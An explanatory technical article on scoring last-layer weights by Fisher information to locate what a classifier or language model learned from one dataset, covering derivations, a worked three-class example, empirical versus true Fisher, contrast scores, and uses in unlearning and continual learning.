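# Locating what a model has learned from a dataset with the Fisher information of its last layer

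## The question and the tools it needs

A neural network is a large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. Developers commonly train one network on several datasets, mixed together or one after another, and what it learns from all of them is stored in the same weights. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) starts from the fact that after training, a set of stored values is all that remains of the network's past experience. Someone who later wants to know which weights hold what the network learned from one dataset has to search among them, usually with no record of which example changed which weight.

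One way to search uses Fisher information, a quantity from statistics. The method scores each weight by how strongly a small change in it affects the network's success at predicting the chosen data. It then takes the highest-scoring weights to be where the network holds what it learned from those data, a claim called a localisation. The last-layer version scores only the weights in the final layer, which produces the predictions.

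The most pressing reason to locate what a model has learned is to remove it. Large language models memorise phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details from their training text. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, note that filtering the data and retraining from scratch is too expensive to be a realistic remedy. That leaves changing the trained weights, and several leading methods for doing so begin by guessing where the unwanted material is stored. Other researchers want to protect what a network learned from old data while it trains on new data. Still others only want to study what a network has stored. For example, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, study how image classifiers store examples they could only have memorised, as opposed to patterns that carry over to new images.

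*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that avoids the search. Before training starts, the developer reserves certain internal units of a language model for data that might later have to be removed, and leaves the other units for everything else. This helps only if the developer knows in advance which data will matter, so a model that already exists still has to be searched.

### From features to predictions

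A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Nearly all of the network is used to turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. Training determines what each feature represents. The last layer, also called the output layer or head, holds one weight for every pairing of a feature with a class. To score a class, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the results, usually along with a constant for the class, called its bias. The total is that class's logit.

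Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through the simplest case, in which the raw pixels are the features and the last layer is the whole model. For clothing images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten categories, that layer has 7,840 weights and ten biases.

Softmax converts logits, which can be negative and need not add up to one, into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook's example has three classes, cat, chicken and dog, with logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding five to all three logits would leave them unchanged.

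Suppose the picture shows a chicken. The log-likelihood of that example is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, here log 0.69, or about −0.37. If the picture had shown a dog, it would have been −2.30. Values nearer zero are better, and the log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum over its examples. The error vector is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, coded as 1 for chicken and 0 for the other classes. Here its entries are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, which means the model gave too much probability to cat and dog and too little to chicken.

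A language model ends in the same way. At each step it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which is classification with a very long list of classes. The features are the model's final hidden state, the numbers its internal layers have computed from the text so far. The last layer and softmax turn that state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) and much other work on language models call the last layer the LM head. The mathematics is the same too. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, use the fact that the head's gradient at each position in a text is built from just the error vector and the final hidden state. They wanted to trace predictions back to training examples, not to find weights, but the same algebra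 applies. The layer and the number of examples are larger, however. With 4,000 features and 50,000 tokens, the last layer has 200 million weights, and a single page of text supplies hundreds of examples, one for each token the model has to predict.

### Gradients and training runs

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that weight alone increases. For a last-layer weight, the slope is the error for the weight's class times the feature the weight multiplies, apart from the sign.

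Training uses these slopes to improve the weights, which begin as random numbers. In stochastic gradient descent, the training program shuffles the data, takes a small batch, computes the gradient on it, and moves every weight a little in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. It then repeats this with the next batch, for thousands or millions of steps. Achille and colleagues treat the slope from a small batch as a noisy version of the slope on the full dataset, so randomness affects every step as well as the starting weights.

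A training run is one complete training of a network, with its own random starting weights and its own order of data. Two runs on identical data finish with different weights but can still perform equally well. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) use this fact in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Because many settings of the weights solve a task, a network is fairly likely to find a solution to a new task close to its solution for the old one. Having many solutions also makes localisation harder, because a list of important weights from one run may not match the list from another.

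### Fisher information

A weight in a trained network has low Fisher information if changing it slightly hardly moves the network's predicted probabilities, and high Fisher information if they move a lot. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* explains that if disturbing a weight makes no difference to performance, the weight could be rounded off, randomised or deleted, and can fairly be said to contain no information about the task. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) uses Fisher information to compare the layers of language models before fine-tuning them (training them further on new data). It states more precisely that, for small changes of equal size, higher Fisher information in the direction of the change means a larger shift in the model's predicted distribution.

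The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so its size grows with the square of their number. Most practical work keeps only the diagonal, whose entries pair each parameter with itself. This gives one sensitivity score per weight but ignores how weights act in combination.

A weight in the last layer has a low Fisher score when its feature is close to zero on the chosen data or when the model has little error on its class. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) suggests that many parameters of a language model score low for another reason: they push the logits of all the likely next tokens up or down together, which largely cancels out because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. That may well be true deep inside a network, but it can't explain low scores in the last layer, where each weight affects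 only one logit.

Fisher information is much older than neural networks. Fisher (1922), in *On the mathematical foundations of theoretical statistics*, set out to give the estimation of unknown quantities a rigorous basis. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, credits the paper's definitions with making a concept of information relevant to statistics, though Francis Edgeworth had published similar ideas in 1908. Stigler (2007), in *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, follows the idea into Fisher's 1925 paper, where what statisticians now call Fisher information appears as the expected square of the slope of the log-likelihood. It limits how precisely an unknown number can be estimated from a sample, and a larger value allows a more precise estimate. A bent coin's chance of heads has a true value whether or not anyone estimates it, but a weight in a neural network has no true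 value in that sense. Machine learning researchers use the formula for a different purpose, to distinguish the parameters that matter from those that do not.

Elastic weight consolidation, a method Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed at DeepMind, made this use of the Fisher information popular. A network that trains on task A and then on task B tends to forget A abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this, the method computes the diagonal Fisher scores on A's data, then trains on B with a penalty that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The higher a weight's score, the stronger the pull. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in one fixed way. Plain training forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all weights preserved more of the old task but left too little freedom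 to learn the next one. Weighting the penalty by the Fisher scores let the network remember the old task and learn the new one.

ICLR Blogposts' *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* tests the penalty on a set of small photographs split into five two-class tasks. Average final accuracy over 30 training runs was 69.5% without the penalty and 84.9% with exactly computed scores, which shows that the scores track something useful. But each task had its own last layer, so the benefit came from protecting the layers underneath and is not direct evidence about last-layer scores. Elastic weight consolidation is still used as a reference point, and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still describes the Fisher diagonal as an importance value for each parameter.

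In the DeepMind paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of digit tasks at different depths. When the pixel shuffling made two tasks very different, the tasks relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared important weights near the output. They attribute this to the inputs having changed while the labels stayed the same. Two datasets with the same classes may therefore rely on much the same weights in the last layer, which could make it hard to find weights there that are important for only one of them.

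### The method in four steps

For the last layer, the procedure is short, and nothing in it alters the model.

1. Choose the dataset whose trace is wanted.
2. Run the trained model on every example and record the features entering the last layer and the error vector leaving it.
3. From these, work out each last-layer weight's gradient on each example, square it, and average the squares over the dataset.
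4. Rank the weights by this average and keep the top of the list, for instance the highest 1%.

The slopes must be squared before they are averaged, because slopes of opposite sign would otherwise cancel. By the end of training, the unsquared slopes average to nearly zero on the training data. The second step also requires a choice of labels. Measuring errors against the dataset's own labels gives the empirical Fisher, while measuring them against labels drawn from the model's predictions gives the true Fisher, and the two can differ.

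The choice of dataset for computing the Fisher matters. Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels, so that it had to memorise them. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights lying along its highest-Fisher directions. In a layer close to the output, though not the last, this separated the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones fairly well when they computed the Fisher on correctly labelled images alone. The separation weakened when they computed it on a sample of all the training data. Each direction combines many weights, so the experiment did not test ranking weights one at a time. The dependence on data should still carry over, because any Fisher score is an average over the examples used to compute it. For the same reason, a detail found in only one of ten thousand documents will barely affect the average.

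### Three claims about a high-scoring weight

Suppose the method ranks a weight near the top for some dataset. Saying that the weight "stores" what the model learned from those data can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The sensitivity claim is that small changes to the weight considerably alter the model's predictions on this dataset. This is close to what the score measures by definition. It may be enough for protecting old abilities, since elastic weight consolidation does not depend on where a weight's value came from.

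The origin claim is that training on this dataset gave the weight its present value. If a language model trains on news and then on medical papers, the last-layer weights for the comma will probably score high on the medical text, which is full of commas that are hard to predict, even if their values come mostly from the news articles. A score can also be misleadingly low, because an example that the model has memorised perfectly leaves almost no error and so adds almost nothing to the score of the weights it shaped. Checking the origin claim takes outside knowledge of what happened in training. Boglioni and colleagues point out that judging one localisation method by another is circular, because it shows only that the two agree. They built models in which the answer was known by letting the details of invented people update only weights picked beforehand.

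The removal claim is that changing the weight removes what the model learned from the dataset, preferably without much other damage. This does not follow from a correct answer about origin, nor does successful removal prove that the right weights were found. In a one-billion-parameter model from the same experiment, an unlearning method called SimNPO suppressed memorised email addresses almost as well as a method that was given their locations. But the weights SimNPO changed matched the weights storing the addresses barely better than chance, scoring 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method given the locations scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, more of the suppressed addresses came back in the SimNPO model than in the other one. SimNPO does not rank last-layer weights by Fisher score, so these figures don't measure how well such a ranking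 would do, but they show that a model can stop producing something while the weights that store it stay largely unchanged.

Removal also comes in degrees. Bernstein and colleagues use "de-memorization" for an operation that harms a network's performance on memorised examples much more than on the rest. They distinguish it from unlearning because it cannot delete only a chosen example. Someone legally required to erase one person's records needs unlearning.

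## How the last-layer score is calculated

Claims about sensitivity, origin and removal all start from the weight's Fisher score. Calculating this score in the last layer takes only multiplication and averaging, so a reader can work through a small case by hand.

### The gradient for one example

The weight w_cj connects feature j to class c. Because each logit is a weighted sum of the features, an increase in w_cj changes the logit of class c by a_j times that increase and does not affect the other logits.

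The log-likelihood of an example is the logit of the correct class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. When the logit of class c goes up, the first part rises at rate 1 if c is the correct class and at rate 0 if it isn't. That is y_c, the entry for c in the coded answer. The second part rises at rate p_c, because its slope is the exponential of that logit divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax formula again. So the log-likelihood changes at rate y_c − p_c. Training programs usually work with the loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and the loss changes at rate p_c − y_c, the error e_c. Multiplying the two rates gives the slope for one weight:

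slope of the loss for w_cj = e_c × a_j

*DyKAF* (2025), a paper about a training algorithm, gives the same derivation in matrix form. The gradient for the whole layer is the outer product e aᵀ, a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Each cell is the row's error times the column's feature. Sweeney (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Updates* that this is exact for any linear head, and uses it on the 128,256-token vocabulary of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The formula also covers a bias, which is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Some language models use the same matrix to read input tokens and to score output tokens. For these models, the formula gives only the part of the gradient that comes through the output, and the matrix's use at the input adds a second part.

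### The empirical and the true score

Squaring the slope and averaging over the dataset gives the empirical score:

empirical score of w_cj = average of e_c² × a_j²

Each prediction's gradient has to be squared separately. Software often returns one gradient for a whole batch or document, and squaring that gradient gives a different quantity.

For the true Fisher, with its labels drawn from the model's predictions, nobody needs to draw any in the last layer. With probability p_c the label would be c, and the error would be p_c − 1. With probability 1 − p_c it would be something else, and the error would be p_c. The expected squared error is p_c(1 − p_c)² + (1 − p_c)p_c², which simplifies to p_c(1 − p_c). Hence:

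true score of w_cj = average of p_c(1 − p_c) × a_j²

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) proves the same result for the logits. For a whole network, though, researchers usually draw labels at random. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical procedure as averaging the squared gradients over a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Bernstein and colleagues avoided the randomness in their image classifiers by summing the squared gradients over all ten classes, weighting each class by its probability. In the last layer, that sum equals p_c(1 − p_c) times the squared feature.

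*An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) gives the product of a squared input and a squared output slope for every fully connected layer, for both the empirical and the true Fisher information. The last layer differs in that its output slope is just the error, so finding it requires no backpropagation through the network.

A paper's name for its score isn't enough to tell which formula it used. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, note that authors close to statistics use "empirical Fisher" for what most machine learning papers call simply the Fisher. Some machine learning papers drop the word "empirical" even when they use the dataset's labels, and some reimplementations of elastic weight consolidation use the empirical version. The empirical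 Fisher takes its labels from the data instead of the model, so despite its name, it isn't an estimate of the true Fisher from a limited sample. How close the two versions are depends on how well the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels.

### A worked example

Suppose a last layer has three classes and two features, and therefore six weights, and that datasets A and B contain one example each. In dataset A, the features are (2, 0.5), the predicted probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the correct class is 1, so the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). In dataset B, the features are (0.2, 3), the predicted probabilities are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the correct class is 3, so the error vector is (0.2, 0.3, −0.5).

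For the weight from feature 1 to class 1, the empirical score on A is 0.3² × 2² = 0.09 × 4 = 0.36. The same calculation gives the other scores.

| Weight | Empirical, A | Empirical, B | True, A | True, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1, feature 1 | 0.36 | 0.0016 | 0.84 | 0.0064 |
| class 1, feature 2 | 0.0225 | 0.36 | 0.0525 | 1.44 |
| class 2, feature 1 | 0.16 | 0.0036 | 0.64 | 0.0084 |
| class 2, feature 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 1.89 |
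| class 3, feature 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| class 3, feature 2 | 0.0025 | 2.25 | 0.0225 | 2.25 |

The top weight is (class 1, feature 1) on A and (class 3, feature 2) on B, where the score is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. Both versions of the Fisher give the same top weights, but only because the class the model gave the highest probability was the correct one each time. The errors in an example always add up to zero, so the error on the correct class is as large as all the others combined, and the empirical score is highest in that class's row. The true score is highest in the row of the class with the highest predicted probability. If the correct class in A had been 3, the errors would have been (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and the top empirical score would have risen to 3.24, at (class 3, feature 1), but the true scores would have stayed the same. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates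 of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, expects the two versions to be close in a trained network but proves that an unfavourable label can make them differ greatly. The choice of version therefore matters when looking for traces of mislabelled or surprising examples.

Because the score is a product, the weight between a feature and a class scores zero if the feature is zero whenever the model makes mistakes on that class, however active the feature is elsewhere and however bad the mistakes are. In a language model, for example, the weight from a feature for chemical vocabulary to the token "acid" scores high on a set of texts only if the feature is active where the model gives "acid" too much or too little probability.

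The score also depends on whether the two factors are large on the same examples, so they have to be multiplied for each example before averaging. If A and B are pooled into one dataset, the correct empirical score for (class 3, feature 1) is the average of 0.04 and 0.01, which is 0.025. Multiplying the average squared error for class 3 (0.13) by the average squared feature 1 (2.02) gives 0.263, about ten times too much, because the large error on class 3 came from B and the large feature 1 came from A. This shortcut also ranks the weight above (class 1, feature 1), which gets 0.131 instead of the correct 0.181. K-FAC, a common approximation for speeding up training, makes the same substitution for the full matrix. That may be good enough for choosing a training step, but it is risky for ranking individual weights, and Sweeney found it misleading for comparing the Fisher matrices of whole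 datasets as well.

### The contrast score

A weight can score high on A because it scores high on everything. To find weights that matter for A in particular, one needs a second dataset to compare with. The contrast score is a weight's score on A divided by the sum of its scores on A and B:

contrast score for A = score on A ÷ (score on A + score on B)

It runs from 0 to 1, and a weight that scores equally on both datasets gets 0.5.

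Unlearning researchers use several scores similar to the contrast score. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) divides each weight's empirical Fisher on the data to forget by its empirical Fisher on the data to keep, and uses the ratio to set the starting values of small add-on matrices used for unlearning. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) scores whole neurons instead of single weights, and tries a ratio, a difference with negative values set to zero, and a version of the difference with an adjustable weight on the data to forget. The plain ratio and the plain difference, applied to the empirical scores above, compare with the contrast score as follows.

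| Weight | Ratio, A to B | Difference, A minus B | Contrast score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| class 1, feature 1 | 225 | 0.358 | 0.996 |
| class 1, feature 2 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.059 |
| class 2, feature 1 | 44 | 0.156 | 0.978 |
| class 2, feature 2 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
| class 3, feature 1 | 4 | 0.030 | 0.800 |
| class 3, feature 2 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

The ratio and the contrast score always rank weights in the same order, because the contrast score is the ratio compressed into the range from 0 to 1. The difference can rank them differently. A weight that scored 0.0002 on A and 0.000001 on B would have a contrast score of 0.995, almost the same as the top weight in the table, though its raw score on A is 1,800 times smaller. The difference would rank it near the bottom. Numerical error also affects tiny scores the most. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which computes the diagonal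 empirical Fisher for each body of text separately, uses logarithms and adds a small floor to keep the numbers stable. For the contrast score, the simplest protection is to also require a minimum raw score on A.

Kunstner and colleagues define both Fishers as sums over examples, but the contrast score needs averages, because sums would favor the larger dataset simply for having more examples. Even with averages, the total score can differ between datasets. The six empirical scores on B add up to 3.44 and those on A to 0.60, because B has larger errors and a larger leading feature. Dividing each dataset's scores by their total first would raise the contrast score of (class 3, feature 1) from 0.80 to 0.96, and that of (class 1, feature 2) from 0.06 to 0.27. The order of the weights would stay the same, but a rule such as "keep everything above 0.9" would pick three weights instead of two, so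 anyone reporting a count of located weights should say whether the scores were put on a common scale.

### What a score predicts about the model's output

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025), in *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, wanted to predict how much a language model's output would shift when they rounded its weights to save memory. Their derivation expands the divergence between the original and the altered model in powers of the change. The constant term is zero, because a model doesn't differ from itself. The linear term is zero as well, because the divergence is at its minimum there. The first term left is the curvature, and the curvature turns out to be the true Fisher matrix F:

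KL divergence ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

Here δ is the list of changes to the weights. If only one weight changes, the formula reduces to half that weight's true score times the square of the change.

On dataset A, raising the weight (class 1, feature 1) by 0.1 raises the logit of class 1 by 0.2 and its probability from 0.70 to 0.74. The formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.84 × 0.01 = 0.0042, and the exact value is 0.0041. For a change of 1, the formula gives 0.42, but the exact value is 0.30. The approximation is meant for small changes, and setting a weight to zero is often not a small change.

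Only the true Fisher has this meaning. *Where to Adapt Matters* correctly describes its diagonal empirical scores as measuring the sensitivity of the observed data's log-likelihood. The empirical score of 0.36 is the square of a slope of 0.6, so raising the weight by 0.1 should improve the log-likelihood of A's one example by about 0.06, and it does. With many examples, the slopes may differ in sign. A high empirical score then means that individual examples respond strongly to the weight, even if the dataset's average log-likelihood hardly changes.

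### What the diagonal leaves out

The full matrix also has entries for pairs of weights. For one example the true Fisher of the last layer is

(diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ aaᵀ

where diag(p) is a square table with the probabilities down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains every product of two probabilities. The sign ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first table by the whole of the second. The first factor describes how the classes interact. For dataset A it is:

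| | class 1 | class 2 | class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| class 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| class 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The second factor, aaᵀ, contains the products of the features, which are 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Together the two factors give a matrix with 36 entries, and the six on its diagonal are the true scores in the earlier table. The empirical version replaces the first factor with eeᵀ. The matrix for a larger dataset is the average of its examples' matrices, but for a language model it is far too big to store.

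Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, give the general rule that the Fisher matrix for any set of weights is the Fisher matrix for the logits, multiplied on both sides by the rates at which the logits change with the weights. In the last layer, those rates are the features. *DyKAF* derives the same expression for the last layer's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the true Fisher there is the exact curvature of the loss, whatever the labels are. For a whole network, Kunstner and colleagues show that the true Fisher captures only part of the curvature.

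Two weights of the same class interact when their features are active together. On dataset A, raising (class 1, feature 1) by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the logit of class 1, and lowering (class 1, feature 2) by 0.4 subtracts 0.2, so the predictions don't change. If both weights go up by the same amounts instead, the logit rises by 0.4 and the full matrix gives a divergence of 0.0168. The diagonal scores give 0.0084 in both cases, because a single score per weight leaves out the interaction.

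Weights of different classes interact through softmax. Raising all three weights attached to feature 1 by 0.1 raises every logit by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change on any input. The diagonal scores still predict a divergence of 0.0092 on A. In the full matrix, the negative entries cancel the positive ones because each row of the class table adds up to zero, as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows in general. Sun compares this with a network that answers a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Without softmax to tie the probabilities together, the class table has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, so the weights of different classes don't interact.

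Averaging over many examples can shrink the interaction between two features if their product is positive about as often as it is negative. The interaction between classes doesn't cancel in this way, because its entry for a shared feature is −p_c p_d × a_j², which is never positive. With only two classes, for example, the predictions depend only on the difference between the two weights attached to each feature. The two classes' errors are equal and opposite, so these weights always have identical scores, and we can't tell from the ranking which of them holds what the model learned.

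How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Orr and colleagues use the diagonal but call it a strong assumption, with no particular reason to expect the other entries to be small. They point out that rotating the coordinates of the weights leaves the problem just as hard but changes the result from the diagonal. In the last layer, replacing the two features with their sum and difference, and adjusting the weights to match, would give the same predictions but different scores.

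They also tested the diagonal by adding random noise to one block of Llama 3.1 8B's weights at a time and comparing the measured divergence with the predicted one. The scores predicted the divergence well, and blocks with higher Fisher information were more sensitive. In the Gemma 3 models, the prediction was too high for some blocks in the early layers. This is good evidence that the scores measure sensitivity to random disturbance. The test is much less informative about the off-diagonal entries, because their contributions cancel on average when the noise is independent from weight to weight. Training and unlearning change many weights in a coordinated way, so the missing entries could matter a good deal there.

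## What the score does and does not measure

A Fisher score measures how sensitive the model's predictions on a dataset are to one weight. Localisation is the stronger claim that the weight holds something the model learned from that dataset. We can test much of the inference from sensitivity to localisation with theory alone.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

Many implementations use the labels in the dataset, and so compute the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues object to this in natural gradient descent, a training method that divides each step by the Fisher matrix so that the parameters change less in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions. Researchers had justified using the empirical Fisher there by arguing that it is itself a curvature matrix, and that it approaches the true Fisher once the model fits the data.

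Kunstner and colleagues counter the first reason with a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The true Fisher then depends only on how the prediction responds to the weights. The empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so it shrinks to zero as the fit improves, even though the curvature of the loss does not. The second reason holds only if the model can express the real label probabilities and has seen enough data for its size. Neural networks rarely meet the data requirement, because they have enough weights to fit their training examples almost perfectly. High accuracy does not guarantee a good approximation either. In examples with logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation for a model with 73% accuracy and a poor one for models with at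 least 85%.

Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the gradient's "non-central second moment" would be a better name for the empirical Fisher. For a single weight, this is the square of the loss's average slope plus the variance of that slope across examples. At the end of training, the average slope on the training data is close to zero, so nearly all of the score is variance. A high empirical score then means that some examples would push the weight strongly up and others strongly down. A weight whose slope is near zero on every example scores low, however much it contributes to correct predictions.

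*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), a paper on unlearning, argues that the critique concerns inverting the Fisher matrix, which magnifies its errors, and so does not apply to a method that never inverts it. Ranking weights doesn't involve inversion either, so the distorted training steps don't matter here. But the empirical Fisher vanishes on well-fitted data even without inversion, and that affects a ranking directly. Kunstner and colleagues are less worried about slow training than about researchers drawing wrong conclusions about neural networks from the empirical Fisher.

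### How much the choice matters in practice

In a comparison for ICLR Blogposts, Gido van de Ven measured how the choice affects continual learning, where a model trains on several tasks in turn. Van de Ven computed the penalty of elastic weight consolidation in five ways and tried each on handwritten digits and on small photographs, both split into five two-class tasks. The table gives each version's final accuracy, averaged over 30 runs at its best penalty strength, and its total training time on the photographs.

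| Version | Digits, accuracy | Photographs, accuracy | Photographs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher, exact, all examples | 99.12% | 84.91% | 972 |
| True Fisher, exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 84.57% | 668 |
| True Fisher, one sampled label per example | 99.12% | 83.77% | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12% | 83.28% | 817 |
| Squared gradients of batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41% | 69.53% | 627 |

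The five versions did about equally well on the digits. On the photographs, the exact score beat the empirical one by 1.6 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7, so chance could account for much of the gap. Van de Ven recommends exact computation, on fewer examples if time is short. That seems sensible, though using any penalty helped roughly ten times as much as choosing the best one.

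These results are less reassuring for localisation than they look, because two versions could protect quite different weights and still reach the same accuracy, and van de Ven did not compare the weights. The comparison also covers only the layers below the last one. In the last layer, there is little reason to use an approximation, since the formula p_c(1 − p_c) × a_j² already averages over every possible label.

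### Squaring the gradient of a batch

The fifth version in the table is probably popular because PyTorch, a widely used software library, normally returns one gradient for a whole batch. Squaring that gradient is quicker than squaring each example's gradient separately. Van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most common version in the field.

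It is a cruder quantity than the empirical Fisher, because slopes of opposite sign cancel before the squaring. For randomly chosen batches, the two quantities are:

empirical score = (average slope)² + variance of the slope

expected batched score = (average slope)² + variance of the slope ÷ batch size

Suppose one weight has a slope of 0.1 on every example, and another has a slope of +1 on half the examples and −1 on the rest. Their empirical scores are 0.01 and 1. With batches of 128, the first weight still scores 0.01, but the second scores 1/128 on average, or about 0.008, so it now ranks below the first.

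If the average slope of every weight is zero, batching divides all the scores by about 128 and does not change their order, apart from noise. This fits van de Ven's finding that the batched version worked about as well as the empirical one, though the two did best at different penalty strengths. On the digits, the batched version needed a strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. But localisation usually concerns one dataset out of several. When a model has finished training on a mixture, the slopes average to zero over the whole mixture, but not necessarily over each part. For example, medical papers may push a weight up and news articles may push it down, so that the two effects cancel. On the medical papers alone, the average slope is then far from zero, and the batched and empirical scores can rank the weights differently.

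Li and colleagues make the best case for the cruder quantity, the square of the summed gradient. If the labels come from the model's own predictions, the expected gradient on every example is zero, so the cross terms between examples cancel on average and squaring the summed gradient gives the same expected result as summing the squared gradients. With the dataset's labels, the two procedures are different biased approximations of the true Fisher. Li and colleagues replaced the empirical Fisher with the running average of squared batch gradients that Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps during training. In six settings, including pruning (deleting weights to shrink a model) and choosing which weights to fine-tune, the replacement performed about as well as the empirical Fisher and better than methods that used neither. In a separate test on photographs split into ten tasks,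 squaring the summed gradient once at the end of training gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the empirical Fisher.

A rough score is often good enough for protecting or pruning weights. But Adam's running average can't locate what a model learned from one dataset, because it combines gradients from everything the model was training on, computed while the weights were still changing.

### Confident predictions

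For the correct class, the part of the score that comes from the error is (1 − p)² in the empirical version and p(1 − p) in the true one, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. The ratio of the true version to the empirical one is p/(1 − p), which grows quickly as the model becomes more confident in the correct class.

| Probability of the correct class | Empirical | True | True ÷ empirical |
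|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

The true score also shrinks, but more slowly. This makes classification different from the regression problem of Kunstner and colleagues, where the true Fisher stays the same size however well the model fits.

The examples that a model still gets wrong can dominate an empirical score. For example, a class might have 1,000 training examples, all with the same feature value, and the model might give the correct class a probability p of 0.99 on 990 of them and 0.1 on the other ten. Those ten examples supply 99% of the empirical score for the class's weight but only 8% of the true score. The true score depends most on examples where the model is undecided, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

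The empirical and true scores can agree even when a model is confident. If its probabilities are accurate, then of every 100 predictions it makes with probability 0.99, one is wrong. The average squared error for the predicted class is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, which is equal to the true score. On its training data, the model may get all 100 right, which lowers the average to 0.0001. Using new data from the same source can raise the empirical score again, but it won't reveal weights that hold details of individual training examples.

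Liu and Chang (2026) observed the effect in a last layer in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. They computed the empirical score on all training images of one class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A heat map of the score was nearly blank, even for the weights of the correct class. They address this by reversing the sign of every logit before computing the score. A class the model is almost sure of then gets a probability near 0, so its squared error is near 1. They tested this on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a model that learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five. Final accuracy over all the classes was 5.8% with ordinary elastic weight consolidation and 58.9% with the reversed logits.

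That is a large gain, but it is evidence about protecting a whole network. Part of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline, since Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found squared batch gradients. The reversed score also no longer measures sensitivity. For an example the model classifies confidently, the score for the correct class is close to the squared feature, so it mostly measures which features are active on that class. This may be a better guide to what the last layer has stored about the class, but it loses the link to KL divergence that justified the Fisher score.

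Removing softmax altogether causes a different problem. Memory Aware Synapses, another method that Liu and Chang tested, scores a weight by its effect on the overall size of the logits. A class with a large negative logit has almost no chance of being predicted, yet this method can give that class's weights high importance. The method's final accuracy on the same ImageNet classes was 13.7%.

*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) deals with small scores differently. Scores computed after training had converged made the penalty only about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss, so the developers computed them at the tenth pass through the data instead. Uniformly small scores do not affect a ranking, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Scoring an earlier version of the model could change the order, and the resulting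 ranking would describe a model that had not finished learning.

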